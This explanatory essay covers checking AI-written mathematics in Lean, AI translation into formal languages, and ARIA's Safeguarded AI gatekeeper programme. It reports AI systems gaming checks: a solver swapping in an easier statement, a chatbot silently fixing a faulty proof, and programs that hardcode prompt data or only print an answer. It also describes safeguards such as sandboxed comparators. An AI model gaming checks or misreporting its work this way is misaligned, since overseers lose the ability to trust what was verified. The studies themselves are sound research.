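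In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A translator might write the conjecture as follows, where ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there are":

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 2) :
    ∃ a b c : ℕ, 4 / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c
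```

This statement has a very short proof. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean defines division by zero as zero. Division of whole numbers rounds down. If n is 5 or more, `4 / n` is 0, and a = b = c = 0 makes the right-hand side 0 too. If n is 3 or 4, the left-hand side is 1, and a = 1 with b = c = 0 works. If n is 2, the left-hand side is 2, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 works. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with the conjecture.

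Writing `(4 : ℚ)` instead of `4` makes Lean use exact fractions throughout and restores the conjecture. Division by zero still gives zero, so the statement also allows sums of only one or two fractions. This is harmless, because applying 1/c = 1/(c + 1) + 1/(c(c + 1)) once or twice turns any shorter sum into one with three fractions. A reader has to do some mathematics to see that rounding ruins the statement but division by zero does not.

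A slip can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that omits "positive", so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A system that can only look for proofs will fail on this version, which may prompt someone to reread it, while one that is also allowed to look for disproofs will refute it immediately.

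Omitting a condition can make a theorem easier or harder to prove, depending on what the theorem claims. A theorem that every object of some kind has a property becomes harder, because it then covers more objects. A theorem that some object exists, or that a general rule fails, becomes easier. Adding a condition does the reverse, and an impossible condition makes any general claim provable. The lecture on auto-formalization gives the example of a theorem that every prime number equal to 4 is odd.

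### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, that are at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, with these bases, 20 = 4² + 3¹ + 3⁰.

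If 1 counts as a power of each base, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. For this criterion, the available numbers are listed in increasing order, starting with 1. If none exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of available numbers, each used at most once.

To apply the criterion, let x be any power greater than 1. For each base d, the powers below x are 1, d, …, dᵐ, where dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the powers below x, taken over all the bases, add up to at least x − 1. So x exceeds their sum by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

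A harder version, published in 1996, excludes the smallest powers, beginning with 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list then starts at 3, and the argument fails at once. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on a Lean discussion forum, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier version in two problem collections in 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem there. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said the problem was easy because Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the solution within hours.

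Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, considered the Lean statement faithful to a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's website. Even a perfect comparison of the Lean with the English would therefore not have revealed the problem. To find the missing hypothesis, someone had to know the 1996 paper or notice that the question was suspiciously easy. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread, observed that this can happen with other unsolved problems, because the literal statement may be much easier to settle than the idea behind it.

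### Proofs of less than the headline

Two different theorems can both be called a disproof of the same conjecture. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for some constant C, n points in the plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with n^(1 + δ) such pairs for a fixed positive δ. For large n this is far more than the conjecture allows, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formal proof of a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, which shows only that no constant C works. His theorem is the exact negation of Erdős's conjecture, but according to the package's description it is weaker than the result with a fixed δ.

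Yang–Mills theory describes forces between subatomic particles. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize Problem. After the release of the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof gives only "weak existence", meaning that some sequence of approximations has a limit. The official problem description accepts such a proof only if it also establishes certain properties of the limit, and Woit says OpenAI's does not. The kernel cannot settle this dispute over what counts as proving existence, because it concerns the prize rules and not the proof.

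In other cases, the formal theorem is only part of what the accompanying paper proves. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 included Lean code for 290 theorems. According to the Xena Project, the code for about 38 of them, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

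Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller audit, in which a website checked 26 of its own Lean files. Thirteen statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved, and the site corrected them. MechGeo's 14 false translations out of 43 are a different measure, because MechGeo counted only statements with counterexamples and would have left out a mistranslation that happened to be true. The other two counts come from comparing the code with the text around it, so they would not include an error like the one in Erdős 124, where the text itself was wrong.

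### AlphaProof's eighty million exercises

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean, from school exercises to olympiad questions. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problems in all. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that DeepMind filtered the translations. Lean itself can reject only badly formed translations.

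The lecture on auto-formalization calls well-formed but unfaithful translations the core failure mode of this method. They do limited damage in training, though, because the kernel can still check whether AlphaProof has proved or disproved a mistranslated problem. Too many trivial statements would waste computing time, but a false statement can be good practice in finding counterexamples.

Faithful translation mattered much more for the IMO 2024 problems, so people translated those by hand. For a hard problem, AlphaProof then generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original. The variants did not have to match any problem written in English, because AlphaProof only had to solve the original. It solved three problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

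### Limits on what counts as a proof

Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. This is convenient while a proof is unfinished, but the warning is easy to miss if the gap is in an earlier theorem that the final one relies on. Lean's reference manual recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including any gaps in the earlier theorems it relies on.

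The same command reveals added axioms. A user may declare any statement to be an axiom, and as Lean's manual warns, a single false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, so strict users allow only the three standard ones that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. This also excludes some honest work, because a mathematician can't adopt an unproved conjecture as an axiom to explore what follows from it.

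The mathematician can, however, make the axiom an assumption of the theorem, proving "if A, then T" instead of adding A as an axiom and proving T. A then no longer appears in the list of axioms, because the unproved claim is now part of the theorem's statement. The lecture describes a project with two such theorems, which share an assumption that nobody has shown to be true. The project openly labels them as conditional, but a reader who checked only the list of axioms would not learn this.

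A strict check also excludes proofs that rely on compiled code for a calculation. The kernel cannot check such a calculation, and independent checkers reject the proof. The user then has to express the calculation in steps the kernel can check, which may take much longer.

These rules limit only which answers users accept, not what people can ask. Human readers must still decide what the theorem means.

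### Fixing the statement in advance

A solver that supplies both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, gives an example in the documentation for its checker. The task is to prove 2 = 2, but the submission proves 1 = 1. The checker rejects the submission because the statements differ.

Lean is broad enough to let users invent notation, so a file can subtly change what a symbol in its own theorem means. Tactics, the programs that build proofs, can do anything on the computer that runs them, including deleting files. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest check it describes for prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

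For this check, a trusted person first writes a file that contains only the statement, and the solver then submits a second file with a proof. A program called the comparator builds the second file in a sandbox. It accepts the proof only if the statement and all the definitions it depends on exactly match those in the first file and the proof uses only allowed axioms.

FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports a less formal version of this precaution. When Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a solution to Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". Lean's own benchmark works similarly. Its statements are written once, and according to Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a solution counts only if the comparator accepts it.

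The check does not catch mistakes in the trusted file. If the careless version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture were in that file, the comparator would accept the trivial proof. The research group Epoch AI uses fixed Lean statements of 68 open Erdős problems and asks models to prove either the conjecture or its negation. An error that makes a statement easier to prove or disprove could therefore let a model succeed without solving the intended problem.

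As with the Riemann proof, the strictest check also runs several independently written checkers, in case one has a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one of them, which can recheck all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original checker. Rechecking a large proof may require expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

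Checking a proof with more kernels does not make the formal statement more faithful to its intended meaning. In the audit by Artificial Wasteland, six kernels accepted all 26 files, including those whose contents the website had overstated.

### Reviewed definitions and their gaps

Requiring statements to use only Mathlib's reviewed definitions makes them much easier to read. Lean's benchmark nearly follows this rule, since it is meant for problems that people can state mostly in existing Mathlib terms, with perhaps a page of additional definitions.

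The rule excludes some famous questions. In November 2025, Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib could not state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Myers noted that collections of formal conjectures are heavily biased towards areas that already have the necessary definitions.

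Forbidding users from adding definitions mostly limits what they can state briefly, because they can often write the full meaning into the statement itself. But the result may be too long to read. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the shapes that polynomial equations describe, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A reviewer would have to understand much of that code whether it appeared as definitions or as one long formula.

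AI systems now write definitions much faster than people can review them. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company has translated the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom Math has also proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

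He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If an error in a definition removed one of the groups from the list, the theorem would be false because the list would be incomplete. This argument works because the theorem's claim is so precise that small errors would probably make it false. It doesn't help with the careless Erdős–Straus statement, where the error made the statement true.

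### A four-dimensional sphere that is not smooth in the usual way

Lean's breadth has let AI systems submit checked answers to questions that narrower formats exclude. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks of open problems ask only for objects that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm. Most open problems don't fit that format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a formal proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Later that month, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) presented a Lean version of Grigori Perelman's proof about three-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians and AI agents completed most of the work in half a month.

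On 4 December 2026, OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if some map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some map and its inverse are both smooth, meaning that one can differentiate them any number of times. The second requirement is stricter. For instance, the map sending x to x³ is smooth, but its inverse has no finite derivative at zero. The conjecture was that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere.

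Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) examines the formal statement, which OpenAI adapted from one in Mathlib. In words, the Lean theorem is that the following claim is false:

```
for every Hausdorff space M with a smooth four-dimensional structure,
    if M is homotopy equivalent to the standard sphere S⁴,
    then M is smoothly equivalent to S⁴
```

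Because this is a disproof, a missing condition could make it trivial. The "Hausdorff" condition excludes certain pathological spaces in which two points cannot be separated. The statement does not explicitly require M to be compact, but a reader who has taken a course in topology would know that this omission is harmless. Compactness excludes infinitely extended spaces, which homotopy equivalence might seem to allow because it is a looser relation than having the same topology. But a standard theorem implies that a four-dimensional space of this kind must be compact if it is homotopy equivalent to the sphere. Michael Freedman's theorem of 1982 then gives it the same topology as the sphere.

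The reader does not need to understand the proof. OpenAI's release contains 327,902 lines of Lean in 1,931 files, and many of them define concepts that appear only in the proof. An odd definition in the proof can't change the meaning of a theorem whose statement does not use it. In the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, unreviewed definitions are part of the statement.

### What a reader has to understand

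The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

Reading only the statements of results from AI systems can save a lot of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that a model found and then formalised in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Some of those statements may depend on long definitions, so the saving varies.

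Someone who reads only the formal statement cannot tell whether the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and produced a valid proof of the theorem.

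Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on fluid motion. A bound stated in one of the paper's lemmas uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result uses five. Another estimate has a different form and proof in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same scrutiny as any other.

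The exotic sphere result has a similar gap between its Lean code and its papers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper uses one method to distinguish the new spaces from the ordinary sphere, while the Lean proof uses another. The Lean theorem establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, but it does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many. Mathematicians have to check those further results by reading the proofs in the six papers, which run to about 465 pages according to ITHome's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*.

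Such checking does find mistakes. A sign error has led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers from October, none of which came with Lean code.

A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true may also need its proof translated out of Lean. In January 2026, an AI system produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* so that more people could follow it. Human readers have to check this version themselves, because the kernel checked only the Lean proof.

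## Experiments on whether a narrower language makes translation more accurate

In experiments where language models translated the same problems into several languages, narrower languages had no consistent advantage in accuracy, even though they allow fewer wrong queries and leave less to judgment. Much of the difference between languages came from how well the models knew each language's notation.

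### The same puzzles in four notations

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested seven models on translating logic puzzles into four notations. In a typical puzzle, Tommi is a tumpus, each tumpus is a wumpus, and the question is whether Tommi is a wumpus. One notation, Pyke, is a narrow language of if-then rules. Answer set programming (ASP), the rule language used for the Yamanashi hospital's rosters, is richer and has two kinds of "not". The other two notations express first-order logic, which combines "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not" freely. One uses ordinary logical symbols, and the other uses the format of NLTK, a Python toolkit.

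Each model received one worked example in the target notation, presented in eight different ways. A solver then answered the translated puzzle. The researchers measured how many translations the solver could read and how many of those led to the right answer. Multiplying the two gives the overall accuracy, so if the solver can read 80% of the translations and 75% of those are right, the score is 60%. The table shows average overall accuracy on two of the three puzzle collections, ProntoQA and ProofWriter:

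| Model | Pyke | ASP | First-order logic (NLTK) | First-order logic (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 20.8% | 6.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 1.4% | 24.0% | 15.8% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 39.9% | 35.0% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 61.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 53.4% | 63.7% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 85.5% |
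| All seven | 45.8% | 53.9% | 60.4% | 65.3% |

The third collection, FOLIO, contains 204 problems, some written by experts. Beiser and colleagues did not try Pyke or ASP on it, because its problems use concepts from classical logic that are practically impossible to encode in those languages. For example, a rule language like Pyke can conclude that Ben is on duty, but not that either Ben or Dev is. The averages in the table therefore do not reflect the main drawback of the narrower languages, which is their limited expressivity.

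Pyke could express the puzzles in the other two collections but scored almost 20 points below first-order logic. Much of that gap probably comes from syntax. DeepSeek-8B scored twice as high in one of the two first-order columns as in the other, though both describe the same logic. In Pyke, models often left out line breaks. In ASP, they confused the two kinds of negation and wrote expressions the solver could not read. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how much of each language the models saw in training.

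The ranking changes with larger models. The three largest all scored higher in ASP than in ordinary first-order notation, although each difference was smaller than the standard error. With the best prompt on the easier collection, DeepSeek-R1 reached at least 98% in all four notations. But when the researchers cut its output limit to a tenth, its average fell to 48% in ASP and 21% in ordinary first-order notation.

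An earlier study, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), compared only Pyke and ASP and also varied how much context the prompt supplied. Accuracy differed by up to 53 points. Beiser and Penz recommend choosing whichever language suits the model, as long as it can express the problem, and using meaningful names, such as `Rains → WetStreet` instead of `p1 → p2`. A human-blind solver should receive only names like `p1`, but a program can substitute these after the translation.

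### Rejected queries and wrong answers

Two languages with similar accuracy can fail in very different ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 translate puzzles into rules for Pyke, first-order logic, and Boolean constraints for the solver Z3. One collection consists of ordering puzzles, which give clues such as "X is to the left of Y". Their figures imply these outcomes for it:

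| Format | Query failed to run | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 26% | 43% | 31% |
| First-order logic | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| Boolean constraints | 6% | 5% | 89% |

The published overall accuracies for the first two formats are close, at 36% and 42%. They are higher than the figures in the last column because they include credit for failed queries at the rate of a random guess. But a user of first-order logic would usually learn that the translation had failed, while a user of the rule language would get a wrong answer more often than a right one.

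First-order logic is very expressive, but it did best on the two collections of if-then puzzles and badly on ordering puzzles, so expressivity does not explain the ranking here either. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4 choose a format for each problem, it scored 96% on a mixture of all three collections, compared with 80% for the best single format.

### Dedicated languages and Python

*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) compares MiniZinc, a dedicated constraint language, with CPMpy and OR-Tools, two libraries for the general-purpose language Python. Seven models wrote queries for 164 scheduling and design problems in each. All three let the user state variables and constraints and leave the search to a solver. A Python program can also do anything else a computer can do, whereas a MiniZinc model can do little except describe a problem.

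In first attempts, the best score was 57% in MiniZinc and 75% in Python. The researchers then gave two of the models much more computing time. Each model wrote ten versions, a program selected one that gave the most common solution, and the model reviewed that version up to ten times:

| | MiniZinc | CPMpy | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, first attempt | 37.8% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.1, more time | 73.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
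| Kimi K2, first attempt | 49.4% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Kimi K2, more time | 72.0% | 89.0% | 82.3% |

The extra time roughly halved GPT-5.1's gap between MiniZinc and CPMpy, but Kimi K2's gap stayed at 17 points. Michailidis and colleagues attribute Python's lead to the large amount of Python in the models' training data. They also attribute CPMpy's results to its convenient constructs.

Translation between proof languages shows the effect of unfamiliar syntax more directly, because the original is already formal and unambiguous. *ITPEval* (2026) includes 1,170 tasks that require translating statements from Lean and two similar languages into HOL Light, an older proof language. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 80.9% of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 25.1%, and three other models in less than 4% each. In most failures, the models wrote text that resembled HOL Light but broke its syntax.

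Help with the syntax can remove this disadvantage. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) compared Python with AMPL, a dedicated optimisation language, on 60 published problems and six from the supply-chain software company Kinaxis. Four models produced 10,560 queries. On the published problems, 41% of GPT-4o's first attempts in AMPL ran, compared with 76% in Python. The researchers then had the model list the objective, variables and constraints before writing the query, and allowed up to five repairs based on error messages. With both changes, 89% of the AMPL queries ran, compared with 68% of the Python queries.

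That comparison is somewhat biased towards AMPL, because the preliminary list often made the Python results worse. With each language in its best setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the exact optimum in 203 of 300 runs with AMPL and 209 with Python. For o4-mini, the figures were 197 and 183. Ayoughi and colleagues think AMPL does well because it resembles the notation of optimisation textbooks, which models have probably seen in training. A designer of a new narrow language could therefore borrow familiar notation.

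### Enforced grammar and ready-made concepts

Developers can also force the translating model to follow a grammar. At each step, the strictest method blocks every next symbol that would break the grammar. In grammar prompting, which Ayoughi and colleagues mention but did not use, the model first predicts the small part of the grammar it needs and then writes within it. Szeider built a MiniZinc tool that checks larger pieces. The model adds or replaces one constraint at a time, and the tool rejects any invalid piece and reports where the error is, so the query is always well formed.

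These methods prevent badly formed queries but not wrong ones. For example, the small robot translator with a fixed menu of temporal-logic patterns still chose the wrong pattern or place for many instructions. Fixing a query's form can also turn a failure to run into a wrong answer. After Kimi K2 reviewed its CPMpy programs once, the number that failed to run fell from 37 to 16, but the number that ran and gave a wrong result or found no solution rose from 17 to 31.

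A curated library also helps by supplying ready-made concepts. CPMpy and MiniZinc both include "global constraints" such as `all_different`. In the puzzle of placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, three uses of `all_different` replace separate comparisons for every pair of queens.

Comparing CPMpy with OR-Tools gives a rough measure of how much such concepts help, since both are Python libraries but CPMpy works at a higher level. On first attempts, GPT-5.1 scored only 1.2 points higher in CPMpy than in OR-Tools, and Kimi K2 only 2.5 points higher. But scores varied less between models in CPMpy. With a one-line description of each function in the prompt, all seven models scored between 66.5% and 70.1%. In OR-Tools, Qwen3-Coder never got much above 55%, while gpt-oss-120b reached 75%. The models could still write ordinary constraints whenever the library had no suitable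 concept, so these figures do not show what would happen if an operator allowed only the library's concepts.

More guidance does not always help. The function descriptions worked better than general modelling advice for five of the seven models in CPMpy, but for only two in MiniZinc. Adding eight solved examples of similar problems made most of the tested models worse. Szeider found that an 800-line prompt worked no better than one of fewer than 50 lines.

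### Weak and strong translators

Weak translators fail largely on syntax, and error messages help them a lot. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) tested five models on 100 problems in MiniZinc. Qwen3-Next solved 47.7% in a single attempt and 69% with up to four repairs. Generating several versions and taking a vote raised this to 78%.

The remaining errors of meaning were harder to fix. Song and Cohen had models write their own tests from the problem description, but revising the queries to pass these tests did not improve the score, because some of the tests were wrong. The score rose to 82.3% only when additional AI agents compared the tests with the candidate queries and could discount faulty tests.

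A stronger translator that can run its own code may solve every problem of this kind. Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Python environment with CPMpy and tested it on an earlier version of Michailidis and colleagues' collection. It solved all 101 problems, while the best fixed procedure had solved about 70%. *CP-Agent* (2025), which describes the system, reports that the agent never had access to the reference models used to check its answers. Before the test, however, Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 reference models. Some earlier failures may therefore have been due to faults in the benchmark, and a real hospital manager's request would still contain such ambiguities.

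A strong translator therefore does not need a narrow language for clearly described puzzles, and it still makes mistakes on harder requests when the language is narrow. In the tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra nearly always wrote valid Cedar, but its policies usually failed the solver's checks. Claude Opus 5.5 made far more mistakes translating English sentences into temporal logic when the sentences had deeply nested conditions, although the target language was the same.

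Most of these benchmarks also leave out requests that the language cannot express, so they cannot measure how often a translator forces such a request into the nearest available query. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) is better designed to measure this. It gives models a planning problem in PDDL, a standard planning language, and a goal in English. The models must either write the goal in PDDL or explain why the given problem has no way to express it. The study counts false positives and false negatives separately from invalid syntax.

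### Right answers from wrong queries

In nearly all the experiments on logic puzzles and optimisation problems, a translation counts as correct if the solver's answer is correct, so a faulty query can pass by luck. Suppose a translator omits the line `apart MonDay MonNight` from the original hospital roster. Nine rosters then tie at 1,200 euros, and three of them satisfy the missing rule. If the solver picks one of the nine at random, the faulty query passes one time in three. On a true-or-false puzzle, a random guess is right half the time.

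Testing the same query on new data catches some of these errors. Michailidis and colleagues had several sets of data for 23 of their problems. GPT-5.1's queries solved 78% of these problems with the data in its prompt, but only 61% with every set. Models often wrote details of the prompt's data, such as the size of a table, into the query as if they were part of the problem.

A translator can also solve the puzzle itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 translations by three models that reveal their full reasoning, unlike Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In 85% of cases, the reasoning included work meant for the solver, such as trying out meeting times. Most of the resulting programs still searched for the answer independently, but 9% of those that ran copied decisions from the reasoning. These included 47 programs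 that only printed an answer. They passed the test whenever that answer was correct, although they contained no usable translation of the problem.

Models did more of the solving themselves when they wrote in Python than when they wrote for Z3 or a planner. On meeting-planning problems, such solving took up 38% of the reasoning with Python and about 18% with Z3, where the solver chooses the order of the meetings. Of the 47 programs that printed an answer, 40 came from one model solving these problems in Python. Languages that leave the search to a solver make it less common for a translator to supply its own answer, but they cannot rule it out, because the translator can write that answer into the query as a constraint.

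Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues hid the data by replacing every name, time and place with a placeholder and supplying the real values only when the program ran. In tests with two models on two kinds of scheduling problem, this removed 97% of the solving without reducing accuracy. A translator for the hospital could write the roster query without access to anyone's pay. This would prevent it from working out the cheapest roster in advance, but it could still leave out an `apart` line.

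## Safeguarded AI: a specification language for systems in the physical world

The puzzles and schedules in those experiments come with all the facts a solver needs. A query about an AI system that runs a power grid also has to describe the grid, the weather and the people who depend on the electricity. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to define formal languages for such queries.

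*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposes putting a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the world. Human experts and AI models write a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. They also write a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. Another AI model searches for a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, and a simple checker verifies the proof. People deploy the system only if the checker accepts the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls approaches built from these parts "guaranteed safe".

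### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the harm that an AI system adds. In words, it requires that

```
P( some person is harmed if the AI system acts,
   and the same person is not harmed if it does nothing )  <  1/10,000
```

Both halves of the condition assume the same chance events, so a storm that strikes in one also strikes in the other. This requirement compares two separate runs, so linear temporal logic cannot express it.

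If the AI system is compared with a grid that nobody controls, and that grid would black out, everyone who relies on it would be harmed anyway. The system could then cause a blackout without breaking the limit, much as the storeroom robot met its specification by shutting the door. Comparing the system with the grid's existing controller would avoid this. The formula also treats an accident that harms one person the same as one that harms a thousand.

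### Two kinds of uncertainty

Probabilities cannot express everything a modeller does not know. Suppose a hospital's mains power fails on a given night with probability 1 in 500. The backup battery fails one time in 100 if the staff have charged it, and always fails if they have forgotten. The chance of losing all power is then 1 in 50,000 if the staff charged the battery and 1 in 500 if they forgot. A modeller who assumes that staff forget half the time gets about 1 in 1,000, but may have no evidence for that assumption.

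The languages ARIA wants would let the modeller list both cases without giving them probabilities, and the proof would have to cover each. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital's system fails because of the uncharged battery. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate model of people might be too complicated for anyone to read. It also suits a human-blind solver, because a list of things people might do doesn't have to explain why they do them. But few systems would pass if the list included everything people might do, and a shorter list assumes that people won't do the things it leaves out, which may be wrong.

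### Proofs about continuous change

A roster has finitely many possibilities, but temperatures and voltages vary continuously, so a checker cannot try every value. Suppose a controller makes the temperature x of a room change at a rate of 20 − x degrees an hour. The room starts between 18 and 22 degrees, and 30 degrees is dangerous. A proof can use the quantity

B = (x − 20)², which changes at the rate −2(x − 20)².

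That rate is never positive, so B never rises. It starts at 4 or less and would have to reach 100 before the room became dangerous, so the room stays safe forever. Engineers call B a barrier function. Such a function may be hard to find, but checking it takes a few lines of algebra.

A similar argument works when the disturbances are random. If B can rise at times but never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 4 in 100. Proving a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require finding a function that separates the starting temperatures from the dangerous ones more sharply.

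Lean could state all this, but Dalrymple wanted a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use and that could connect models from different fields. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model should change electricity demand in a model of the grid. He therefore wanted the programme to define a common framework in which users could build their own modelling languages, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world. The framework would have to cover differential equations, random processes and neural networks, including the AI controller itself.

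ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the tooling work lists 22 theory projects that share this task. They aim to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages, which they had not completed as of May 2026.

### From power grids to firewalls

The first thesis proposed to demonstrate the method in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine UK teams received places in the applications part of the programme. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

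In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He widened the purpose of the tools from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

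ARIA will not go ahead with a planned second phase of physical applications, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, succeeded Dalrymple as director. Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026:

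| | First thesis, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
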